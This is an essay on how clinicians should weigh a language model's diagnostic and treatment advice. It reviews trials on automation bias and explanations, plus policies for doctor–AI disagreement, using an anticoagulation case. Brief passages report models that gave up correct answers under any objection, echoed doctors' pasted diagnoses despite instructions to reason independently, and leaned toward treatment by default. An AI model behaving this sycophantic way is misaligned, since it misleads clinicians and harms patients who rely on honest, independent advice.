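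Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, but in medicine some mistakes do more harm than others. If following bad advice did three times as much harm as following good advice prevented, the change would be *ar* − 3*bs*. Always following the better model would then produce a net loss of 4 points instead of a gain of 12, while the selective doctor would still have a large net gain. Parker would need such weights to compare the harm of a clot with that of a bleed.

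The formula leaves out cases where a model's argument leads the doctor to an answer that neither had at first. Parker also can't tell which group a single case belongs to. Trials can at least suggest how often doctors switch when they should and when they shouldn't.

### Trials of doctors with and without a model

Early results were discouraging. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some doctors a language model along with their usual references and others only the references. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 doctors, those with the model had a median score of 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had the model took little of the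 good advice available to them.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases to test whether a better way for doctors and the model to work together would help. The trial ran in December 2024 and January 2025 with 70 US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine. The researchers instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyze each case independently, compare its diagnoses with the doctor's in a table of evidence for and against each one, and then invite discussion. One group of doctors read the model's analysis before answering. The other answered first, then consulted the model and could revise.

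Doctors who read the model's analysis before answering averaged 85 percent. Those who answered first averaged 75 percent with ordinary references and 82 percent after consulting the model. The model alone scored 87 percent, which did not differ significantly from either group's final result.

Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the improvement on the earlier trial. That is plausible, but they didn't compare the design directly with an ordinary chatbot. Their doctors were also more used to generative AI. Eight percent had never used it, compared with 32 percent in the earlier trial. And the doctors who revised their answers had a second look at each case, which might have helped a little even without a model.

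Among doctors who answered before seeing the model's advice, scores for final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Yet about 96 percent of all participants said the model's recommendations made them more confident in their list of diagnoses. A doctor's growing confidence is therefore a poor sign of whether the model has helped with a given patient.

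*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called PULSE on 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease. PULSE uses a language model to propose diagnoses over several rounds, searches the medical literature for the leading ones and then refines its answer. Its first choice was right in 57.3 percent of cases, compared with 65.9 percent for the one senior specialist in the study, 34.6 percent for junior specialists and 23.4 percent for doctors in specialist training.

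Five junior specialists made their own diagnoses, read PULSE's output and then diagnosed the cases again. They corrected between 35 and 47 percent of their wrong diagnoses, which understates *r* because PULSE was also wrong in some of those cases. All five improved, reaching accuracies between 47.6 and 56.1 percent, but none beat PULSE alone. Six other doctors had PULSE's output from the start. The three junior specialists among them scored between 45.1 and 59.8 percent, and the three trainees between 48.8 and 62.2 percent. At least two of these six did better than PULSE.

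The gains were largest where doctors had the least experience. For the rarest diseases, the five junior specialists' scores varied widely without PULSE, but all fell between 46.7 and 50 percent with it. Huang and colleagues call this co-reasoning, but PULSE worked only from the case and didn't revise its answer in response to the doctors. What the doctors did was closer to reading a consultant's letter than to the exchange of reasons that Salloch and Eriksen have in mind.

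### What explanations add to an answer

Parker's model gives an argument as well as a recommendation, and a 2026 radiology trial tested whether adding an argument makes a difference. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues showed 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Every case had a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without a model. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three forms: a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

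Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without a model, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer. The short answer added 5.0 points and the list added 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning helped radiologists recognize and correct its errors. Their data on how often the radiologists and the model gave the same diagnosis only partly support this conclusion.

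| Form of output | Model right, explanation right | Model right, explanation wrong | Model wrong, explanation right | Model wrong, explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

When the model was wrong, about 30 percent of radiologists gave its diagnosis whether they saw step-by-step reasoning or the short answer, far fewer than with the list. Step-by-step reasoning had an advantage over the short answer because radiologists matched the model more often when its diagnosis was right, particularly if its explanation was faulty. If they had been checking the reasoning closely, a faulty explanation should have made them more suspicious.

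Another part of the advantage came from better answers, since asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75 to 80 percent. A rough calculation from the rates in the table suggests that this could account for between one and five of the 7.2 points. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model was right in all three forms or wrong in all three, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant, though this left fewer cases and removed those where the form mattered most. A separate analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the output still favored step-by-step reasoning. The trial is therefore good evidence that this way of using GPT-4 helped radiologists, but weaker evidence that the benefit came from reading the reasons.

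Experiments on skin disease, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, separated the answer from the explanation more cleanly. Participants saw an AI prediction alone or with an explanation, which in one version came from a language model. According to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), a language model's explanation improved lay people's accuracy by 13.4 percent when the prediction was right and reduced it by 21.1 percent when the prediction was wrong, compared with a 14.6 percent reduction for a wrong prediction with no explanation. If these are percentage points, the explained predictions would help lay people on average only if the AI was right more than about 61 percent of the time.

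Primary care physicians resisted wrong explanations better. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 percent with the language model's explanations and 25.8 percent with the prediction alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. With the explanations, the physicians' confidence did better match whether they were right. That is useful in itself, because a doctor who knows when to be unsure can order another test or call a colleague.

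Expertise may not fully explain the difference between the two groups, because they had different tasks. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that lay people decided whether a mole was cancerous, while physicians listed possible skin diseases. Still, medical knowledge plausibly protects people from bad medical arguments. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* adds that participants often found vague, generic explanations more convincing. A claim that the 75-year-old's scan shows "concerning features" is harder to refute than a claim that the clot is in a main artery.

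### When the advice is wrong

Good models make few errors, so trials that use them provide little evidence about *s*, the rate at which doctors abandon a right answer. Some researchers have therefore planted errors in the model's recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Half could consult error-free recommendations from ChatGPT-4o on six cases, while the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six.

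Doctors with the error-free advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those with the flawed advice. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases and the second group's in 76.1 percent, a gap of 18.3 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about 37 points. Using the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent of participants consulted it.

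A model in ordinary use is unlikely to be wrong in half its cases, so these figures don't predict what will happen on a ward. The trial also had no group without a model, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. But it shows that doctors were still quite vulnerable to plausible errors after 20 hours of training.

Doctors also defer to systems that give no reasons. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

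Automation bias is hard to measure partly because doctors and models often make the same mistakes independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) allowed for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a study in which thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI system generated diagnostic suggestions in every consultation but displayed them in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 percent of the time, compared with 38.8 percent for doctors who couldn't see it. The suggestion may therefore have caused only about 17 percentage points of the agreement, and with so few consultations even that difference could be due to chance.

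Overall the system helped the doctors, whose lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6 percent of consultations when they could see its suggestions and 62.3 percent when they could not. The doctors without suggestions had no reference works either, so the system's advantage over ordinary practice would probably be smaller. The article lists Medsys AI, the company that makes the system, among its author affiliations.

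### Why the results differ

Differences in the formula's four quantities explain much of the apparent conflict between the trials. Doctors who know less than the model have a larger *a* and more to gain. This fits PULSE's effect on trainees and the results of *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, in which a model's lists helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Planting errors in the model's advice makes *b* large, so a trial that does this will show harm even if its doctors respond to advice as doctors do in other trials.

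Doctors also differ in how readily they switch. According to Medical Economics, highly trained experts are the most prone to "algorithm aversion", a tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. Algorithm aversion lowers *r*, and automation bias raises *s*. The same doctor can show both, ignoring the model about a familiar disease and trusting it too much about an unfamiliar one.

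The studies also make different comparisons. Goh and colleagues let doctors without a model use their normal references, Cusacovich and colleagues did not, and the trial in Pakistan compared good advice with bad. Scores for a written argument, a first diagnosis and a list of three diagnoses can change by different amounts. In the Spanish consultations, for instance, the improvement in first diagnoses alone was inconclusive. Nearly all these results concern diagnosis from written or simulated cases, while Parker's decision is about treatment.

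*AI Consilium* (2026) cites 2026 reviews that pool many such trials. On several measures of diagnosis, doctors with a language model do better on average than doctors alone, but the benefit varies a lot, and the reviews warn of bias in the trials and in which ones get published. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 studies which found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. Both findings can be true. The imaginary doctor who switched sometimes improved from 68 to 75.6 percent but still scored below the model alone, which scored 80.

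Adam Rodman, who worked on both the Goh and the Everett trials, and Laura Zwaan argue in the 2026 editorial *We need a new paradigm to think about generative AI* that researchers should test whether a doctor and a model together diagnose better than the doctor alone, even if the model is imperfect. Doctors already benefit from second opinions from colleagues who are sometimes wrong. A model and a doctor may also have different biases. For example, the model may start from how common a disease is in the population, while the doctor adjusts for the patients who come to the clinic. If their answers differ, the disagreement can prompt the doctor to reconsider.

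This is the right comparison for deciding whether to give Parker a model, since no hospital would have the model examine and treat the 75-year-old by itself. The model's score when working alone is still useful, because if the pair does much worse than the model, the doctors are probably rejecting good advice, and the hospital should find out why.

### Whether models should show doctors their reasons

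In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that people should stop asking models to give users reasons for their answers. They accept that a chain of thought can make a model more accurate, but they object to presenting it as an explanation.

Lack and colleagues begin with how the text reads. A chain of thought contains phrases like "upon reconsidering the evidence", which a person thinking aloud might use. Such phrases make the model look able to judge and decide, and therefore like something a doctor could hand a judgment to. The researchers call this humanlike presentation the "vehicle" of deference. It makes deference possible but doesn't explain why anyone would defer, since everyone can think and yet there are many people nobody would ask to calculate a drug dose.

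Lack and colleagues argue that people defer because of perceived authority, the belief that the other party knows more or judges better. People have long regarded machines as precise and objective, and language models gain further authority by seeming to understand. Lack and colleagues borrow the concept of pre-emption from the philosophy of authority, in which an expert's judgment replaces one's own weighing of the evidence instead of adding to it. They cite an earlier study in which an AI explanation contradicted known medical facts and some participants responded that "the model must know something I don't".

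They think some deference is justified. People rightly trust a calculator because they understand what it does and doesn't do. But they worry that a model's stated reasons can make people feel they understand it when they don't, since those reasons may not reflect how the model reached its answer. They add that people who see a model do one task well tend to assume it can do related ones. For example, someone might infer from its skill at detecting pneumonia on chest scans that it is good at diagnosis in general. Parker would make this mistake by trusting the model's advice about anticoagulants because it had correctly suspected the clot.

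The mammography experiment supports half of this account. Ten correct suggestions in a row gave the supposed product authority, and the radiologists then made serious errors by following its suggestions. But the product offered only a category, without reasoning or anything humanlike. Deference therefore doesn't require humanlike text, though such text may still increase it.

In the radiology trial, radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning matched the model's wrong diagnoses about as often as those shown the short answer, and far less often than those shown the list. Lack and colleagues write that explanations seem to make people more likely to follow wrong recommendations, but step-by-step reasoning did not have that effect here. The group that saw the most reasoning also had the best results. These findings count against discouraging such reasoning for all users.

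However, Lack and colleagues recommend letting the model reason but showing only its answer, and the trial didn't test that. The radiologists who saw short answers got them from a less accurate model that hadn't reasoned step by step. A proper test would give every group the same diagnoses and vary only whether the reasons were visible. The skin disease experiments come closer to that design, and there the reasons harmed lay people who received wrong predictions. For physicians, the reasons made no clear difference to accuracy but improved the match between confidence and correctness.

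Lack and colleagues' advice looks sound for patients who consult a chatbot alone, but the evidence doesn't yet support extending it to doctors. They acknowledge that experienced physicians are more resistant and that a chain of thought doesn't necessarily increase deference, and their article offers no new data. Hiding the reasons would also prevent Parker from checking them. But Lack and colleagues are right that even a faithful explanation doesn't ensure that a doctor rejects a wrong answer.

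### Forming a view before reading the model's answer

A common recommendation is that doctors commit to their own view before they see the model's. Many of the German trainees whom Dreher and colleagues interviewed already work this way. The skin disease experiments support the recommendation. HospiMedica reports that people relied more on the AI when they saw explanations before forming their own assessment.

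Other evidence favors reading the model's analysis first. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who read it before answering scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than doctors who answered first. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which diagnostic suggestions helped if they came before doctors had formed a hypothesis and did little if they came later. Reading the analysis first probably makes doctors more willing to accept the model's answer whether it is right or wrong, so both *r* and *s* rise. When the model is clearly better than the doctors, as it was on Everett and colleagues' cases, the benefit outweighs the harm on average.

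But that trial changed two things at once. The doctors who answered first also had to paste their answers into the model, and its output tended to favor those answers even though it was instructed to analyze the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the model's own list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48 percent of cases where it had been given them, and in 3 percent where it had not. Doctors who answered first may therefore have done worse partly because the model repeated their own opinions back to them, the same problem that Lopez and colleagues found when they gave models a clinician's list.

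PULSE avoided this problem because it was given only the case. Surprisingly, the specialists who diagnosed first agreed with it more than those who had its output from the start. The correlation between PULSE's answers and theirs ranged from 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.60 for specialists who worked with PULSE throughout. Diagnosing first didn't stop them from changing their answers, and changing them was usually sensible because PULSE was much more accurate than they were. This is weak evidence about the effect of order in general, because each group had different doctors and there were only eight specialists in all.

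Parker would probably do best to write down a view and a level of confidence before reading the model's answer, but to keep both from the model, as Lopez and colleagues advise for models that are easily swayed. The note will show any disagreement with the model's answer. If Parker read that answer first, nobody could say afterwards what Parker would have thought without it, and Parker might mistake the model's view for an independent one. In an emergency, or in a field where Parker knows little, reading the model's answer first may be worth the loss of independence.

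### Asking for evidence that could change the plan

Forming a view first won't help a doctor much if they then read the model's answer only to confirm it. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians work through complex cases with language models. Left to themselves, the clinicians mostly asked simple questions, scanned the answer for one detail that confirmed what they thought, and moved on. They used the model to look things up, though they had given it enough information for a discussion.

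Five of the 12 clinicians were asked to first write a referral note to a specialist about the patient, then use it as their prompt. This led them to engage more deeply with the model's answers, likely in part because writing a referral note forces the writer to state the question and the facts that matter. The technique is promising but unproven, because Rahdari and colleagues studied how clinicians worked, not whether they reached better decisions.

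Parker can also ask directly for evidence against each plan. The table in Everett and colleagues' trial similarly listed supporting and conflicting findings for every diagnosis. Specific findings give a doctor something to check. One participant pointed out that the model had described a patient as having a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F, and the model revised its account of the symptoms. A general statement that the clinical picture suggested infection would have been much harder to correct.

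Lists of alternatives need more care. When the model was wrong, radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses gave the model's first choice more than twice as often as those who saw a short answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list feels complete, which discourages people from thinking of anything else. Parker should ask what is missing from the list as well as which item on it is best. For example, if the model compares only the full dose and monitoring, it has left out a short course of anticoagulants.

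In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied which pieces of information help doctors think. Twenty-five physicians saw eight kinds of cue while deciding how to treat patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which guidelines leave much to judgment. The cues included unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done for similar patients, a recommended plan, and the patient's predicted risk under whichever plan the physician selected.

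Sivaraman and colleagues asked physicians to think aloud and recorded how the cues influenced them. Some cues helped physicians resolve contradictions in the evidence, some brought up alternatives, and others strengthened a preference for one plan. Physicians found a cue valuable when it concerned an open decision, fitted what they were trying to do at that moment, and told them something they didn't already know. This suggests that Parker would get more from an estimate of this patient's bleeding risk under each plan than from another paragraph on the dangers of lung clots. The study doesn't show whether patients would get better treatment.

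### Losing the skill to catch a model's mistakes

All this advice depends on the doctor being able to recognize a bad argument. One trainee in Dreher and colleagues' study said that to notice an error, "I have to have a certain amount of knowledge." If doctors lose that knowledge by relying on models, or never acquire it, they will be worse at telling a model's good advice from its bad advice.

Among the 100 imaginary patients, there were 8 whom only the doctor got right. If the doctor's skills decline and the doctor now gets 4 of those 8 wrong too, the doctor's own accuracy falls from 68 to 64 percent. The best possible result for the pair also falls, from 88 to 84 percent, because neither has the right answer for those 4 patients. A hospital that looked only at the model's accuracy would see no change, since the model still scores 80 percent.

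Specialists may lose skills they once had. Medical Economics reports that researchers have documented such a loss among endoscopists (doctors who examine the digestive tract with a camera) after they used AI assistance during colonoscopies. That software helps with a visual task, so the finding may not carry over to reasoning about a diagnosis or treatment with a language model. But doctors could lose reasoning skills in the same way, because people get less practice at whatever software does for them.

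Trainees may never develop the skills in the first place. Seven of Dreher and colleagues' 17 trainees thought general practitioners were especially tempted to adopt a model's answers, because their field is so broad and they often have no colleague to consult. Four thought inexperienced doctors were more easily influenced. The mammography experiment supports this view, since wrong suggestions hurt the least experienced radiologists' performance most, but it does not show that using AI keeps novices from becoming experts.

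Models might speed up learning. Huang and colleagues propose using them to give trainees immediate feedback on many simulated cases of rare diseases, which could otherwise take years of practice to encounter. In their study, trainees with PULSE did far better than trainees without it. But they had PULSE's output in front of them when they made their diagnoses, so the scores don't show whether they learned anything that would help with later patients.

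Medical schools have begun to experiment with teaching this judgment. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked with a chatbot in a custom-built application. Doctors in the Pakistan trial had 20 hours of such instruction, and the results suggest that it won't be enough by itself. Practice at diagnosing without help may matter more, because doctors need it to notice when the model is wrong. Hospitals could have both trainees and specialists handle some cases before seeing any AI output, and track those unaided results over several years to see whether their doctors can still disagree with the model for good reasons.

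## Handling a disagreement between doctor and model

Suppose Dr. Parker has checked the model's argument for the full dose, found no outright error, and still prefers monitoring. Pozzi and colleagues sort existing proposals for such cases into three policies: the doctor defers to the system, the doctor overrules it, or a second doctor is brought in. They accept that each is sometimes right, but argue that none works as a general rule.

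### Deferring to the system

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision-making* (2021), Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argue that a doctor who wants true beliefs should defer to a system that is better at finding the truth. The doctor's trained intuition may sometimes excuse departing from the system's advice, but the doctor then has to justify doing so. Bjerring and Busch also warn that deferring in this way will violate central principles of patient-centered medicine, because nobody can explain to the patient why the opaque system recommends one treatment over another.

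Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, are more cautious. In their example, as Pozzi and colleagues describe it, a dermatologist and an algorithm classify the same skin lesion differently, with about equal confidence. Experts probably supplied the diagnoses used to train and test the algorithm, so several colleagues in effect outvote the dermatologist, and deferring "would seem like a reasonable choice". But Grote and Berens also argue that such algorithms bring trade-offs in knowledge and ethics rather than simply improving decisions, so "deference" describes their position only loosely.

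Deferring to the model works best when a question has one right answer and the doctor and the model see the same evidence. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), doctors diagnosed images of the ear and then saw an AI system's recommendation. Their diagnosis differed from it in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They switched to its answer in 395 of these and were then right 95.9 percent of the time, compared with 31.7 percent when they rejected it. The published counts imply that the doctors' first diagnosis was right in at most 46 of the 499 disagreements, while always deferring would have been right in at least 379.

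The clot case lacks both features. PE-TER, the imagined system in the original case, compares the patient's data with the records and outcomes of similar patients. Parker has heard about the earlier trouble with anticoagulants and can see that the patient is stable. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that the two have different evidence and make different kinds of mistakes, so a good average record isn't enough to make the system the authority. They add that researchers often exaggerate how well AI performs. That complaint is now less convincing for diagnosis than for treatment decisions like Parker's.

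### Letting the doctor overrule it

Many laws and guidelines call for a person to be able to override a medical AI system. The European Union's AI Act requires this for high-risk systems, and the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association recommend something similar. These texts give little guidance on when a doctor should use that power. Pozzi and colleagues object that a doctor who simply dislikes algorithms could use it to reject reliable advice. To illustrate the danger, they cite a rollercoaster crash at the British theme park Alton Towers that seriously injured five people after staff overruled the Smiler ride's computerized safety system. They concede that documented medical cases are lacking.

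In interviews for *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (2026), several cardiologists and patients wanted doctors to check the system's results and overrule them when necessary. Cardiologists also said they would rely on the system if it confirmed what they already thought. A doctor who relies on the system only when it agrees with them will learn almost nothing from it, however accurate it is.

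Doctors who have the authority to overrule a model may still find it hard to do so. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. To skip the biopsy, the specialist has to document the decision, justify it and reassure the patient, who could come to harm if the tool was right. Following the tool may mean an unnecessary procedure, but it is easier to defend. A doctor may also worry about how a jury would see the disagreement. Even when a hospital gives its doctors the final decision, they may therefore routinely defer to the tool.

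If Parker overrules the model, the patient gets monitoring, which may well be the right plan. Pozzi and colleagues worry that Parker would then lose what the recommendation could contribute, such as prompting Parker to consider a short course of anticoagulants. But a doctor who has the power to overrule the model can still consider that option. Their objection applies more to doctors who treat the choice as all or nothing than to the rule that the doctor decides.

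### Calling a second doctor

*Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2022) begins with disagreement between two doctors. Each should take the other's view as seriously as their own, since both are qualified and have the same evidence. They can then exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they see what further evidence they need.

They argue that a machine can't take part in this exchange because it responds only to data, whatever reasons the doctor offers. Its record of accuracy shows how often it is right in general but can't establish who is right about this patient. The doctor therefore can't refute the machine or responsibly ignore it, and carries the burden of proof alone. Following the machine would leave the disagreement unresolved.

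Their solution is the "rule of disagreement", which requires another physician's opinion if the system contradicts the doctor's diagnosis. If the system agrees, nothing more has to happen. Hospitals could then use AI for routine confirmation and save their doctors' time for disputed cases.

Jongsma and Sand replied in a 2022 commentary that the burden of proof should be symmetrical, because a doctor and a system that agree can both be wrong. In the discussion of reliance, the doctor and the model were both wrong about 12 of the 100 imaginary patients. If they gave 9 of those 12 the same wrong diagnosis, nobody would recheck those 9 under the rule of disagreement.

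But the same numbers partly support Kempt and Nagel. When the doctor and the model agree, they are right for 60 of 69 patients, or 87 percent. When they disagree, the doctor is right for only 8 of 31, or 26 percent. A hospital with few doctors to spare should have them review the disagreements first. It could also recheck a sample of the agreements, especially where a missed diagnosis would be deadly.

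Pozzi and colleagues raise two other objections in the clot case. Lung clots need prompt treatment, so waiting for another doctor could harm the patient. The second doctor might also propose a third treatment, such as a clot-dissolving drug, leaving Parker with more disagreement than before. On the first objection, this patient is stable and Parker was already planning to watch and wait, so there is probably time to telephone a hematologist. The objection would be strong for a large clot in a collapsing patient. The second objection is stronger here, but a third proposal that comes with reasons may still help. A more basic limit is that the hematologist knows no better than Parker how much this patient would mind another bleed.

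A doctor who disagrees with a model can seek more information before deferring to it or overruling it. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (2026) includes a survey that asked cardiologists what they would do if AI advice contradicted their judgment on whether a patient has coronary artery disease. The most common response was to order more tests, and many said they would seek advice or a second opinion. These are stated intentions, not observed behavior, but they make sense for a question that a test can answer.

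### Finding the source of the disagreement

Pozzi and colleagues think the three policies share some mistaken assumptions: that doctors must always resolve a disagreement, that they should do so by deciding who has more authority, and that agreement is safe. They propose first asking what the disagreement is about. The table applies their distinctions to the clot case and adds a next step that would suit each kind of disagreement.

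| Subject of disagreement | In the clot case | Useful next step |
|---|---|---|
| Which evidence is available | The model has the scan and the record, while Parker has also talked to the patient | Give the model the missing facts, or order a test |
| How much the evidence counts | Both know about the past bleed but differ on how far it raises the risk | Look for studies of similar patients, or ask a specialist |
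| What matters most | Both accept the same risks but differ on which harm is worse | Ask the patient |

Two doctors may read the evidence differently and still choose the same drug, or accept the same scan and choose different treatments. Parker and the system may even follow the same principle of caution, one to avoid a bleed and the other to avoid a clot.

On this view, a disagreement is useful because it shows Parker that the case is less certain than it seemed. Parker could repeat a test, adjust a dose, postpone part of the treatment or refer the patient. Pozzi and colleagues also think that disagreement about treatment creates a duty to monitor the patient and be open about the diagnosis and the basis for the decision.

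They conclude that no standard procedure could fit every disagreement, which is probably true. But they criticize the power to overrule for being too vague to guide doctors, and their own proposal has a similar weakness. A doctor on a night shift needs to know who makes the decision when the patient needs treatment and the source of the disagreement is still unclear. A hospital could ask its doctors to look for the source first and name someone to make the decision if time runs out.

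*Computer Says*, an August 2026 editorial in the same journal by Starke, Drogt and Jongsma, also treats disagreement as a sign of uncertainty and calls for AI systems to mark the limits of their advice. Where a decision depends on the patient's experience, the system could warn that this information is missing. In the clot case, it would warn Parker that the recommendation takes no account of the patient's dread of bleeding. Starke and colleagues acknowledge that too much caution can also mislead when the evidence is strong. Doctors would probably stop reading a warning that appeared under every answer.

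### When the adviser can defend its advice

These proposals mostly assume a system that can't state and defend its reasons. A language model can help Parker find where they disagree. Parker can ask what clot risk and bleeding risk the recommendation is based on, and whether it accounts for the clot's small size. If the model changes its recommendation after Parker supplies a missing fact, the disagreement may have been about evidence and may now be resolved.

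This weakens part of Kempt and Nagel's case for a second doctor. They compare the machine to a colleague who disagrees with the doctor in charge and dies before they can talk. They think the doctor shouldn't adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, however good the colleague's record, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it. But suppose the colleague left a letter pointing out a laboratory result that the doctor had overlooked. The doctor could check the result, change the diagnosis and defend the change without the colleague. A model's argument can serve the same purpose when Parker can check the evidence it relies on.

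They also warned that if doctors could adjust how a machine interprets data, doctors would keep adjusting it until the result looked sensible to them, and the machine would no longer be a check on their judgment. This worry applies more strongly to language models than to the systems they had in mind, because a doctor can adjust a chatbot's interpretation by typing another message. Lopez and colleagues found that some models changed their answers after nearly every objection, right or wrong. Parker should therefore record the model's first answer and note which new fact, if any, changed it.

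Parker might ask a second model to settle the disagreement. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) warns against counting repeated agreement among AI agents as a second opinion. A later agent adds assurance only if it goes back to the original material and finds new evidence, a gap or an unsupported claim. Calling an agent a "radiologist" adds nothing unless its reasoning shows a radiologist's expertise. If two agents contradict each other about a finding, the doctor should treat it as uncertain.

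### When both sides accept the same facts

Suppose, purely for illustration, that Parker and the model agree about the risks. The full dose would cut this patient's risk of another clot from 4 percent to 1 percent and raise the risk of a major bleed from 2 percent to 6 percent. Count the harm of a clot as 1, and let a bleed be *w* times as bad. The expected harm per 100 such patients is then:

monitoring: 4 + 2*w*

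full dose: 1 + 6*w*

The full dose is better when 1 + 6*w* is less than 4 + 2*w*, that is, when *w* is below 0.75. The full dose prevents three more clots but causes four more bleeds, so it is worthwhile only if four bleeds are less bad than three clots.

Recommending the full dose on these figures implies that a bleed is less than three quarters as bad as a clot, even if the model's text never makes that comparison. Parker's preference for monitoring implies that a bleed is worse than that. Neither choice is a medical mistake. A more accurate model wouldn't settle the dispute, because the figures leave out how bad each outcome would be for this patient.

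The threshold still depends on the facts. If the full dose raised the risk of a bleed only to 4 percent, it would be the better choice whenever *w* was below 1.5. Parker should therefore check the estimates before concluding that the dispute is only about values.

The same method can test the short course of anticoagulants that Pozzi and colleagues suggest as a compromise. Suppose patients on this course have a 2 percent risk of a clot and a 3 percent risk of a bleed. The table gives the expected harm per 100 patients for three values of *w*.

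| Plan | *w* = 0.25 | *w* = 0.75 | *w* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 4.5 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Short course | 2.75 | 4.25 | 11 |
| Full dose | 2.5 | 5.5 | 19 |

On these numbers, the short course is best for anyone whose *w* is between one third and 2. But a compromise isn't necessarily good. If the short course left a 3.5 percent risk of a clot and a 5 percent risk of a bleed, one of the other plans would be better at every value of *w*.

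Few patients could state a value for *w*, but Parker can explain that among 100 similar people, this drug would prevent another clot in three and cause a serious bleed in four. Parker should also find out why the patient is afraid. If the patient believes that the drug makes a bleed almost certain, Parker should correct that. If the earlier trouble with anticoagulants suggests that this patient bleeds more easily than most, Parker should raise the estimated risk above 6 percent. Any remaining fear belongs in *w*. Counting the same experience in both the risk estimate and *w* would exaggerate the case for monitoring.

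### Computer paternalism

If nobody asks the patient, the model's implicit value of *w* may decide the treatment. The ethicist Rosalind McDougall warned of this in *Computer Knows Best?* (2019), which discusses IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that ranked cancer treatments. Ranking treatments by length of survival suits patients who want that above all, but not those who would give up some time for a better quality of life. Over decades, medicine has moved away from "doctor knows best", and McDougall feared that such systems would replace it with "computer knows best". She recommended designing them so that the patient's values can change the ranking.

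Language models seem to offer this flexibility, because anyone can type in what the patient wants. But a model may still favor one choice by default. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (2026) tested three chatbots on whether to treat or watch unruptured brain aneurysms, bulges in an artery that could burst. This resembles Parker's problem, since treatment and waiting both carry risks. The chatbots agreed with a team of specialists in 71.6 to 80 percent of cases. ChatGPT recommended treatment significantly more often than the team, however the researchers worded the case. Gemini did so when the case was written in the third person, but the bias was no longer detectable when the same case was told in the patient's voice. Claude showed no significant bias in either direction.

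The specialists' decisions aren't a perfect standard, since they may not have matched what each patient wanted either. Still, Gemini's results suggest that whether a doctor writes "a 75-year-old with a small clot" or "I am 75 and have a small clot" could affect the advice. Values can also come from outside the consultation. Isaac Kohane of Harvard has compared his own choices about which patients to see first with those of models. In Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025), he warns that hospitals could end up with tools that serve insurers and administrators instead of patients.

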